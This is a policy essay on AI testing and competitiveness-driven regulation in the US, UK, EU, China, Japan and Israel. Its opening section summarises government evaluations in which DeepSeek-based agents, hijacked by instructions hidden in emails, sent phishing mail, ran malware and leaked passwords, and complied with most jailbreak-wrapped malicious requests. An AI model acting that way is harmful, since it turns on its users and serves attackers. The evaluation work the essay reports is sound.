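CAISI's best-known publications are about Chinese systems. The first, released on 30 September 2025, compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The centre used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

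Two of the main findings are about safety. The first is about hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. The second is about jailbreaking, or wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

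Three other findings are about national performance. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had nevertheless risen by nearly 1,000% since January. The cost finding is the weakest of the three because it shows only that one American model was cheaper.

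The remaining finding is that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Users have reason to want to know this, but the test covered only Chinese government claims, so it doesn't show whether American models repeat misleading claims from the US government.

Lutnick's only conclusion from all this was that "American AI dominates". The safety results support that claim only in relative terms. A model that complies with 8% of malicious requests is much safer than one that complies with 94%, but someone who can try many times may need only one answer. A report written purely to assess safety would probably have treated the 8% as a problem too.

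Later evaluations were less flattering to the United States. In November 2025, NIST found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. By July 2026, Chinese progress was harder to dismiss. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when Z.ai released it in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, then only about four months old. The decision to publish these results suggests that officials were not trying to produce propaganda.

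The comparisons of ability are also technically careful. NIST's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were private, so that developers couldn't train on the answers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, DeepSeek scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private software test built by CAISI, the scores were 44% and 78%. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell just as sharply as DeepSeek, from 73% to 41%, so DeepSeek's drop doesn't show that it trained on the public questions. PortBench may be harder, and in that case the public test hides real differences between models.

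Ability and danger overlap most in cybersecurity. A model that can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it is useful to the country that has it and dangerous in the wrong hands, so one score can measure both. High mathematics scores alone, by contrast, are very weak evidence about safety. In summer 2026, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 on their preliminary cyber tests, and NIST reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Network defenders need to know that, whichever country is ahead.

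Every separate model evaluation in NIST's list of CAISI's work since June 2025 is of a Chinese system, with American models used for comparison. The reason may be partly practical, since anyone can download an open Chinese model and publish the results, while an unreleased American model comes with a confidentiality agreement. Even so, the public gets detailed warnings about Chinese models, which CAISI can't get fixed, and few details about the American models that it can.

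### Money, staff and a place in law

Few figures on the centre's budget and staff are public. Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in the 2024 fiscal year, much less than the cost of training a single leading model. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. That month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. It dismissed about 70 in March, far fewer than staff had feared. In June, NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that CAISI would stay inside the agency. Many of the agency's units had acting heads at the time.

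CAISI is small and has to draw on outside resources. It developed DualChem with Scale under a cooperative research agreement, which lets the government contribute staff and equipment but not pay its partner. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field officials cared about. The arrangement gives CAISI expertise it might not be able to afford, but also makes it depend on a firm that sells testing to both companies and governments. Under another agreement, with the General Services Administration, CAISI helps evaluate AI that federal agencies buy.

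The centre also had no law establishing it, so Lutnick could change its name and tasks with an announcement, and a successor could close it the same way. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorize funding, though Congress would still have to provide the money separately (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The draft from the House Science Committee (2026) called it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Two senators from each party had introduced a bill on AI standards and evaluation tools in February (U.S. Senate's *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026)), so government testing evidently has wider support than the word "safety".

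### Did national security narrow the work or save it?

Carvao (2025), writing a month after the announcement, saw the new name as a real change in the government's priorities, away from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". The March agreement, the disappearance of work on fake content and the new task of opposing foreign regulation all support this reading.

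The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, was more optimistic. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. The institute's later work on chemistry, uplift and incidents supports this view. The institute was also in danger, because no statute established it and Trump had revoked the Biden order behind much of its work. National security gave an administration that disliked "AI safety" a reason to keep the testers. It is impossible to know whether the administration would have kept them otherwise.

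Both readings fit the evidence because they concern different risks. Officials can justify tests for biological weapons as national security, and tests for reliability as a way to help customers trust American products. Neither argument gives officials much reason to protect a job applicant rejected by a biased system or someone whose face appears in a fake video, because these people are usually not the buyers and the harm to them is not usually a matter of national defence. The older idea of trustworthy AI explicitly covered them, and they have lost the most from the change.

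Even CAISI's protected work depends on what officials want from it. Its tests were useful to the White House in 2025 because they showed DeepSeek far behind American models, and again in 2026 because officials wanted to examine new American models before release. The arrangement would come under more strain if a test showed that a profitable American model was too dangerous to sell, because CAISI's mission includes both finding such dangers and helping the American AI industry.

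## Do agencies in other countries reason the same way?

Governments outside the United States also defend AI decisions by pointing to what other countries are doing, but few expect to win a race. British ministers mostly want AI companies to invest in Britain rather than elsewhere, and the European Commission worries that Europe is failing to keep up. The results have varied widely. Britain pressed its competition authority to support growth but dropped a copyright plan meant to attract AI developers. The European Union delayed some safety duties and added new bans.

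### Britain drops the word "safety"

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* argued that a sharper focus on security would raise public confidence in AI, speed up its adoption and so produce growth. Ministers repeated the point ten days later in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), writing of their plans for an AI industry that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks". Raimondo had made the same argument from trust. Kyle's announcement did not mention a race or China.

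The institute would no longer "focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek called this a significant departure from the aim ministers set in November 2023, which was to explore all the risks, including social harms. But Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. If they were right, the institute had been doing little about bias, and ministers were mainly dropping a promise to address it. At most, the change displaced a small amount of work, and growth was one of the official reasons for it.

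The renamed institute continued to cover severe risks. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would look for ways to stop people making child sexual abuse images with AI. In the statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), ministers warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore stayed explicitly within the institute's remit, whereas Lutnick's list of tasks for CAISI did not mention it.

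The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected to the UK institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, because frontier models have security flaws that make them dangerous in military systems. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services on the day it renamed the institute. Another unit runs that agreement, but the government now hopes to benefit from a company whose models its own institute tests.

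### A competition authority under orders to help growth

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers and enforces competition and consumer law. On 21 January 2025 ministers replaced its chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, who once ran Amazon's British business. The government's announcement, *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025), described the change as "a bid to boost growth" and said that Bokkerink had resigned. According to the BBC's *Government ousts UK competition watchdog chair*, ministers forced him out because they doubted the CMA's commitment to growth and wanted to send a signal while two of them were looking for investors at Davos.

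The CMA had tried to avoid this. It had told the government only eight days earlier that it was "fully supportive" of the focus on growth, the law firm Willkie notes. When he left, Bokkerink warned that competition authorities could become "vulnerable to short-term expediency or vested interests", Retail Week reported.

The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), which ministers issued in May, gives the CMA written instructions covering every matter on which it has discretion. When the CMA chooses what to investigate or which remedy to impose, it should consider prioritising steps that help growth and investment, and should support competitiveness in eight favoured sectors. When it uses its powers over large digital companies, it should help deliver the government's AI action plan. Ministers also wrote that the CMA must always carry out its legal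 functions independently.

The government left the law unchanged and tried to influence the choices the law leaves open. In the United States, *Heckler v. Chaney* largely prevents courts from reviewing agencies' choices about which cases to pursue.

One instruction, that the CMA should consider what foreign agencies are already doing and avoid duplicating it, could matter a good deal for AI. If an American developer buys a start-up and the EU and the US are both reviewing the deal, the CMA now has an official reason to leave it to them. The UK government's *Consultation outcome* (2025) reports that people who responded to the draft asked that the CMA never act, or fail to act, just because other countries had. The government replied that its wording still allows parallel action, but that such action should be timely and coherent.

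It is hard to point to an AI case that came out differently because of the steer, though a decision not to investigate may leave no public record, as at the FTC. *The big growth reset in competition law* (Eben and Reader, 2025) calls this one of the most turbulent periods in the CMA's history. Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent chair highlights the political tightrope* reports that the CMA has been trying to become faster and more predictable, and that Gurr's permanent appointment went ahead despite some concern about the authority's approach to enforcement.

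The public actions of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) don't look like surrender. In September 2026 it was working on rules to make Google offer users a choice of search services, though Koopman (2026) notes in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* that ChatGPT and similar assistants might not be among them. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November, the CMA responded the same day. Its *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reminded companies that consumer law applies to agents as to any other product, so they must not mislead customers or impose unfair terms. The FTC had taken much the same position on agents that October.

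The growth steer allows for this, because ministers also asked the CMA to promote growth through consumer trust. Some of the steer's critics also accept the goal of growth and dispute only how to reach it. In *Bottleneck Britain*, the think tank IPPR argues that Britain will gain from AI only if the benefits spread beyond a handful of companies, and that this requires more competition enforcement. American opponents of national champions make a similar case.

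### The copyright plan that failed

British copyright law allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. According to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), an earlier government decided to permit it for any purpose, without letting authors opt out, but later dropped the plan. In December 2024 a new government proposed a compromise.

The UK Intellectual Property Office made the competitiveness argument explicitly in *Copyright and AI* (2024). It complained that leading developers train their models in countries with clearer or more permissive rules, and said that a law requiring a licence in every case was "highly likely to make the UK significantly less competitive" than the EU and the United States. The rivals in this argument are allies, because any country with a power supply and a lenient copyright law can attract a data centre.

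The government preferred to let developers copy any work they could lawfully access, unless the owner had reserved the rights in a form that software can read. A newspaper could do this by adding an instruction to its website telling AI crawlers to stay away. A freelance photographer would find this harder, because her pictures also appear on her clients' sites, which she doesn't control. The most widely used standard, robots.txt, blocks crawlers from all or part of a site and can't reserve the rights in a single picture wherever it appears.

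Officials received 11,520 responses. Only 3% supported the government's preferred option, 10% wanted to leave the law alone, and 81% wanted to make licences compulsory in all cases. Many people had used template letters from campaign groups, so these figures are a better measure of how well the creative industries had organized than of public opinion. The dispute held up a data bill as it passed back and forth between the two houses of Parliament. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), the deadlock ended in a compromise in which the government promised to publish a report and an economic assessment of its options by 18 March 2026.

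That promise made officials examine the competitiveness argument. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that it was uncertain whether copyright reform would bring significant AI investment, or how much the country would gain from such investment. Developers choose where to train partly by the price of energy and the supply of computing power, and they can train in one country and sell in another. In 2025 the High Court held, in a case brought by Getty Images, that a model trained abroad is not an infringing copy if it doesn't contain copies of the works. The ruling is under appeal, but while it stands, a company that trains its model in Texas and offers it in London doesn't need a British exception. A small British firm adapting a model to its own field might benefit more from one, since it can't easily move the work overseas.

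The opt-out also had a problem that redrafting could not fix. If most owners used it, developers would still have too little data to train in Britain, but if few owners used it because it was too difficult, authors would be trying to sell licences for material that developers could take for free. Several AI companies opposed the plan for the first reason, and some in the industry complained that it wouldn't make Britain competitive because it would be stricter than the rules elsewhere.

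The government therefore withdrew its preference for the opt-out. It went further than the US Copyright Office by doubting that changing copyright would make the country much more competitive. But it reached this view only after authors and their supporters in Parliament had made the plan politically damaging, and it might have been less sceptical without their opposition.

Authors kept the existing law but have gained little else. The government decided to collect more evidence and has not introduced the disclosure rules they wanted. Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with more than 10,000 signatures, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data. Ministers replied in August 2026 that they would look at best practice. By then it was unclear who was responsible, because Andy Burnham's government had abolished the technology department, and some of its parts had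 still not been reassigned in September, according to Koopman's *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (2026). The committee chair Caroline Dinenage had to ask which minister was in charge in a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026).

Australia was considering a similar opt-out plan in October 2026, according to a leak reported in International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

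### Japan and Israel

In its March 2026 report, the British government listed Japan, the United States and the EU as places where developers can, or claim they can, train on public material without negotiating licences. It expected such laws to encourage AI development there. The Japanese law does not present its exception as a move in an international competition, although the British account makes it sound like one.

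Japan's legislature passed Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act in 2018. It lets anyone use a work for purposes such as data analysis, as long as the aim is not for people to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses and the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright owner. The article doesn't mention competitiveness, and the Act's stated purpose is the development of culture. Officials did hope that flexible exceptions would help new data businesses, but they were thinking of big data and search, more than four years before ChatGPT. Japan had also had a narrower exception for data analysis since 2010.

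An expert subcommittee of Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained the article's limits in guidance published in 2024. A developer may normally copy millions of novels to train a general model. The exception does not cover training a model on one illustrator's pictures so that it will reproduce what is original in them, or copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. The guidance does not bind the courts. Its main purpose was to reduce uncertainty after authors and performers had complained, and it deals with legal limits, not with Japan's position against other countries. Those who treat the Japanese rule as a way to compete with other countries are mostly commentators and foreign governments.

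In December 2022, lawyers at Israel's justice ministry published an opinion that training on copyrighted works is generally lawful, mainly under Israel's fair use provision, which resembles the American one. They hoped that removing legal doubt would encourage innovation and help Israeli companies compete in both machine learning and creative work. But they relied on the ordinary legal argument that training extracts patterns and facts, which copyright doesn't protect, and uses the works for a new purpose.

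The ministry made an exception for a developer who trains only on one author's works to compete with that author, and it left the model's outputs to ordinary copyright law. The opinion is guidance, and an Israeli court may disagree with it. As in *Desjardins*, the American patent decision, officials mentioned the national interest alongside a legal argument that didn't depend on it. In both Japan and Israel, the interest at risk was authors' income, not safety.

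### Europe delays the rules for high-risk AI

The closest foreign parallel to the American cases is the EU's delay of the main duties in its 2024 AI Act, the most ambitious AI safety law in any large economy. The Act treats AI as high-risk when companies or governments use it for purposes such as hiring, education, credit or policing, or as a safety component in products like medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their data, document how the systems work, make human oversight possible and show that the systems are reliable. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

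In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them as part of a "digital omnibus", a bill that amends several laws at once. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) begins with a promise to strengthen the EU's competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens, and refers to existing policies "to make the EU a global leader in AI". Valdis Dombrovskis, the economy commissioner, said Europe couldn't "afford to pay the price for failing to keep up", as quoted in Mondaq's *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

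The Commission also had a practical reason to wait. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national bodies that would check compliance. For example, the Act requires a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants to use suitable data, but without a standard the firm has to guess how much testing for bias is enough. A regulator who later disagreed could penalize it. This problem would justify waiting even if no other country were developing AI.

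The late standards make it hard to know how much the competitiveness argument contributed. According to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the trade association has led the industry's campaign for simpler rules since early 2025, and industry would probably have asked for relief even if the standards had been ready. The Commission could have only postponed the duties for one fixed period. It instead added a long list of permanent concessions, which the late standards explain less well. It estimated total savings of about €297 million to €433 million, less than one euro for each EU resident, and did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the changes technical.

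Digital rights groups objected to the package, fearing it would weaken oversight and postpone the high-risk rules without a clear timetable, because the Commission had tied the start date to the arrival of standards, according to EPR's *European Commission AI Act simplification package*. However, the Commission had also set latest possible dates, which Parliament and the member states made fixed. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). The fixed dates give companies certainty, but the public can no longer benefit from an earlier start if the standards are ready sooner.

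The European Union's final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. Its opening recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, give late standards and a heavier burden than expected as reasons for the delay. They describe the relief as coming "without reducing the level of protection" and omit the Commission's original appeal to competitiveness. Someone who read only the recitals would take the delay for an administrative matter, although the proposal presented it as a policy for catching up.

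The legislators also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Neither ban was among the measures the Commission had listed in November. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable result and the provider hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

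The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the largest models, gained a bigger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned. It can now evaluate and restrict these models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The National Law Review therefore warned companies not to mistake the omnibus for a general pause.

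The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* slightly overstates the case in claiming that nothing already in force was rolled back. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but companies now only have to take measures that support such knowledge. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience, so some products may permanently escape the high-risk duties.

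The delay is a partial displacement. The EU had decided to protect job applicants and borrowers starting in August 2026, but they will now have to rely on older laws for another 16 months. Competitiveness was an official reason for proposing the delay. But like the duties in the American AI Diffusion Rule, these duties had never applied, and unlike BIS, the EU kept them and set a date for them to start.

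### China softens a draft but keeps control of content

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft measures on generative AI for comment. The final version, which it issued with six other bodies in July, imposed several much lighter burdens than the draft. The measures took effect on 15 August.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
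|---|---|---|
| Research | No express exemption | Exempt if the developer doesn't offer the service to the public in China |
| Training data | The provider is responsible for its accuracy | The provider must take measures to improve its accuracy |
| False output | Generated content should be true and accurate | The provider must take measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Unlawful output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repetition | Act promptly, by retraining or other means, and report to the authorities |
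| Security assessment | Before offering any service to the public | For services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values and not undermine the state | Same |

Under China's final measures, officials are to give equal weight to development and security, and to encourage innovation in domestic algorithms, chips and software. The measures don't mention a race with the United States. Chinese officials deliberate in private, so outsiders have to infer their motives. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and the bodies that signed the final version included China's economic planning commission and its science and industry ministries. All this suggests some officials worried about falling behind.

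Part of the change has a simpler explanation. Nobody knows how to build a language model that never makes a false statement, so a regulator enforcing the draft literally would have had to ban all language models. Chinese companies and lawyers pointed out such problems during the comment period. The research exemption is harder to explain this way, because a laboratory can comply with data rules whether or not it has customers. It looks more like an attempt to let Chinese developers experiment.

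Chinese officials relaxed duties that would have protected users from false information, but kept the political limits on content and the assessment of services that could mobilize people. The desire to compete evidently had less influence where the Communist Party saw a threat to its own control. Chinese developers therefore still face burdens that American developers don't, which counts against the common claim in American submissions that rules bind only American developers.

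### What depends on the argument, and what on the institutions?

The British cases allow the best comparison, because one government made a similar argument about growth three times within five months. It quickly replaced the CMA's chair and renamed the safety institute, both of which it could do by announcement. Its plan to change copyright law, which needed Parliament, failed, even though the argument for it was no weaker and officials had worked it out in much more detail.

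Legal form had a similar effect in Europe. Unlike BIS with the Diffusion Rule, the Commission could not suspend the AI Act's duties alone. It had to send a bill to Parliament and the member states, which took almost eight months and let them add the bans. When a proposal based on competitiveness needs a legislature's approval, the legislature usually adds priorities of its own. In China, the regulator could rewrite its own draft, and outsiders can only guess who persuaded it to do so.

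Organized opposition mattered too, but it did not protect everyone equally. British authors have trade associations, famous supporters and an income to defend. The people whom European hiring software will wrongly reject in 2027 don't yet know it will happen to them, and the digital rights groups that spoke for them did not stop the delay. Britain and the EU both dropped or postponed work on bias while doing more about sexual abuse images, which have identifiable victims and which hardly anyone will defend. The American standards agency made a similar choice about bias.

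The framing seems mainly to affect which changes officials propose. Britain wanted to attract investors, so it looked for rules that might drive them away, and copyright was an obvious candidate. American officials who see China as the opponent also ask which technology to withhold from it, a question that hardly arises for a government competing with Texas and France for investment. But Britain and the EU both tried to loosen rules without claiming to be in a race that one country would win, so a government can put growth ahead of a safeguard without the race framing.

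## What evidence is there that such decisions help a country lead?

A competitiveness argument combines a factual claim, that a decision will help the country lead, with a legal conclusion, that the agency may decide on that ground. One can be right even if the other is wrong. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court accepted that poverty can harm people's health, but the EPA still couldn't consider that harm. Congress lets BIS act to promote American leadership, but BIS can still be wrong about what produces it. Within three months in 2025, officials used competitiveness arguments first to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then to allow them, and it is hard to see how both could have been the better choice.

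### What the agencies offered as evidence

American agencies have published little evidence for the factual claim.

| Decision | Claim about leadership or innovation | Support in the published reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright Office study, May 2025 | Supporting both the AI and creative industries would best further US leadership | Figures on licensing income, but nothing linking them to leadership |
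| Withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | The rule would have stifled American innovation | Assertion |
| *Desjardins* patent ruling, September 2025 | Excluding AI inventions endangers US leadership | Assertion |
| Cancellation of the Rytr order, December 2025 | The order unduly burdened AI innovation | A finding that Rytr had broken no law, but no estimate of the burden |

When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it set numerical limits, but these only cap what China gains and are not evidence that the United States gains anything.

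The law explains much of this. The patent panel and the FTC didn't need the claim to reach their results, and BIS, which may rely on it, doesn't have to defend its reasoning in court under the APA. Agencies may also have analysis they haven't published, and some of BIS's is probably classified.

CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models against American ones measured which country was ahead, but could not show whether any agency's decision had caused that lead. British officials came closer to testing the claim that such decisions help a country lead when they had to assess their copyright plan, and they ended up unsure whether it was true.

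### Abiri's three assumptions

The agencies offer so little evidence that most of it has to come from outside researchers. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* for the belief that a country should put off overseeing AI until it has won the race. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if a lead lasts, oversight slows developers enough to matter, and arriving first brings more security than the missing safeguards would have. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

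Abiri argues against an extreme position, that every month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk. Officials seldom have to go that far. An official can defend dropping a single expensive test that catches nothing, even if leads don't last long. Abiri's objections are therefore strongest against sweeping claims, such as that safeguards in general will make a country lose the race.

### How long does a lead last?

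Abiri's main evidence is how fast Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

More recent measurements put the gap at a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best model with downloadable weights. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

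Other measurements of open models give somewhat different results. The research group Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A LessWrong forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag, which it puts at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. By contrast, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on one index when it launched in October.

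All of these compare open models with closed ones. They also roughly compare China with the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. An unreleased American model would make the true gap larger, as Raschka acknowledges, and a better closed Chinese model would make it smaller. The gap also grows by one day each day until the next open release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

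Chinese hardware is much further behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million, and that its best chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Multiplying these ratios gives Huawei roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output of computing power. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

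Of all the AI computing power installed since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The largest data centres also differ in size. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to count the cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They used the count to estimate the site's electrical capacity, then combined that with chip sales data to estimate its computing power as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2.

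So a country can be years behind in chips and only months behind in models. Abiri gives several reasons. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same ability, many publish their models, and researchers take what they know to new employers. Matching a known result is also easier than producing it first. But a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the American advantage in computing power would matter more for the economy than benchmark scores at a single point in time. It also predicted that China would probably match American models in 2025, but by Raschka's measure China had still not quite done so in December 2026.

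The relevant gap depends on the decision. The American lead in chips has lasted, and there is fairly good evidence that government decisions helped produce it. Somala and Bye attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to American controls, which restrict the sale to China of the machines needed to print the densest chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Abiri objects that controls also pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. That is probably true, and would help explain why their models are so close to American ones.

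The evidence that relaxing safety rules preserves a lead is much weaker. Suppose a rule required every new American model to spend 30 days in testing before release. If Chinese developers carried on as before, the gap would fall from 93 days to 63. Each American release would come 30 days later than it otherwise would have, so the gap would stay at 63 days unless the tests also slowed the research behind the next model.

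A short lead doesn't entirely support Abiri's argument, though. Thirty days is a third of a three-month lead but a small part of a three-year one, so the closer the race, the more each delay matters to people who believe there is one. Some strategists also expect small leads to grow, because a country with better AI can use it to make more progress. Raschka's figures show no clear sign of this so far. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. But any such effect might not appear until AI does much more of the research.

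### Does regulation slow innovation?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in its 2025 submission to the White House that light rules had made America the digital leader. US officials chose flexible, market-friendly internet policies in the 1990s, and by 2022 the digital economy produced about 10% of US output. The institute wrote that the European Union had "written itself out of the race" with heavy regulation. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar argument to Europeans in Paris a month earlier, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

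Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe has fallen behind but blames causes other than digital regulation. Abiri lists these as shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. Whatever privacy law requires, a European founder may struggle to raise money, fear ruin if the company fails, and find it hard to hire abroad. The timing of the EU's best-known digital law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), supports Bradford's argument, because the law has applied only since 2018, when Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated their markets.

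Bradford's explanation does not rule out regulation as a cause, however, because bankruptcy, immigration and labour laws are regulation too. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), one of the best studies finding that regulation reduces innovation, concerns labour law. It examines French companies, which face many more obligations once they have 50 employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules. The paper estimates that this reduced innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%.

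Digital rules can also do economic harm. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and cut new arrivals by half. Bradford concedes that such laws are hardest on small firms, but this effect is larger than her argument suggests.

Even so, a costly rule doesn't necessarily put a country behind. The GDPR applies to American developers with European users as well as to European developers, so it raised costs for both. An American safety rule for every AI product sold in the United States, including Chinese products, would also raise costs for both domestic and foreign developers. But a rule about how companies train models on American soil would mainly burden companies that train there. Lehane's complaint about rules that bind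 only American companies is therefore much stronger against a training rule.

Abiri goes further than Bradford and argues that good rules can speed up innovation. This is the Porter hypothesis, which the business professor Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995 for environmental rules. A factory could save money by reusing its solvent, but its managers might not look into this until a rule stops them from releasing it into the air. They might then spend $1 million on equipment to capture the solvent and save $1.2 million by reusing it.

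Economists distinguish a weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that strict rules make companies invent cleaner methods, from a strong version, that the companies end up more competitive. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec and colleagues, 2013) found the weak version fairly well established but the evidence for the strong one mixed. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimated that stricter air rules lowered the productivity of polluting plants by at least 2.6%. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, whose 2017 review Abiri cites, concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. These findings make it hard to believe either that environmental rules ruin industries or that they are a good way to gain a competitive lead.

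An AI developer could benefit as Porter described if a compulsory test exposed a fault that would have driven customers away. Testing whether a model will help with nerve agents does not bring that benefit. Abiri's evidence from other fields is also limited. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let them charge fees and set deadlines, but this compares a well-funded review with a slower one, not with having no review. The survey in which 57% of institutional investors wanted regulatory clarity was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, not AI.

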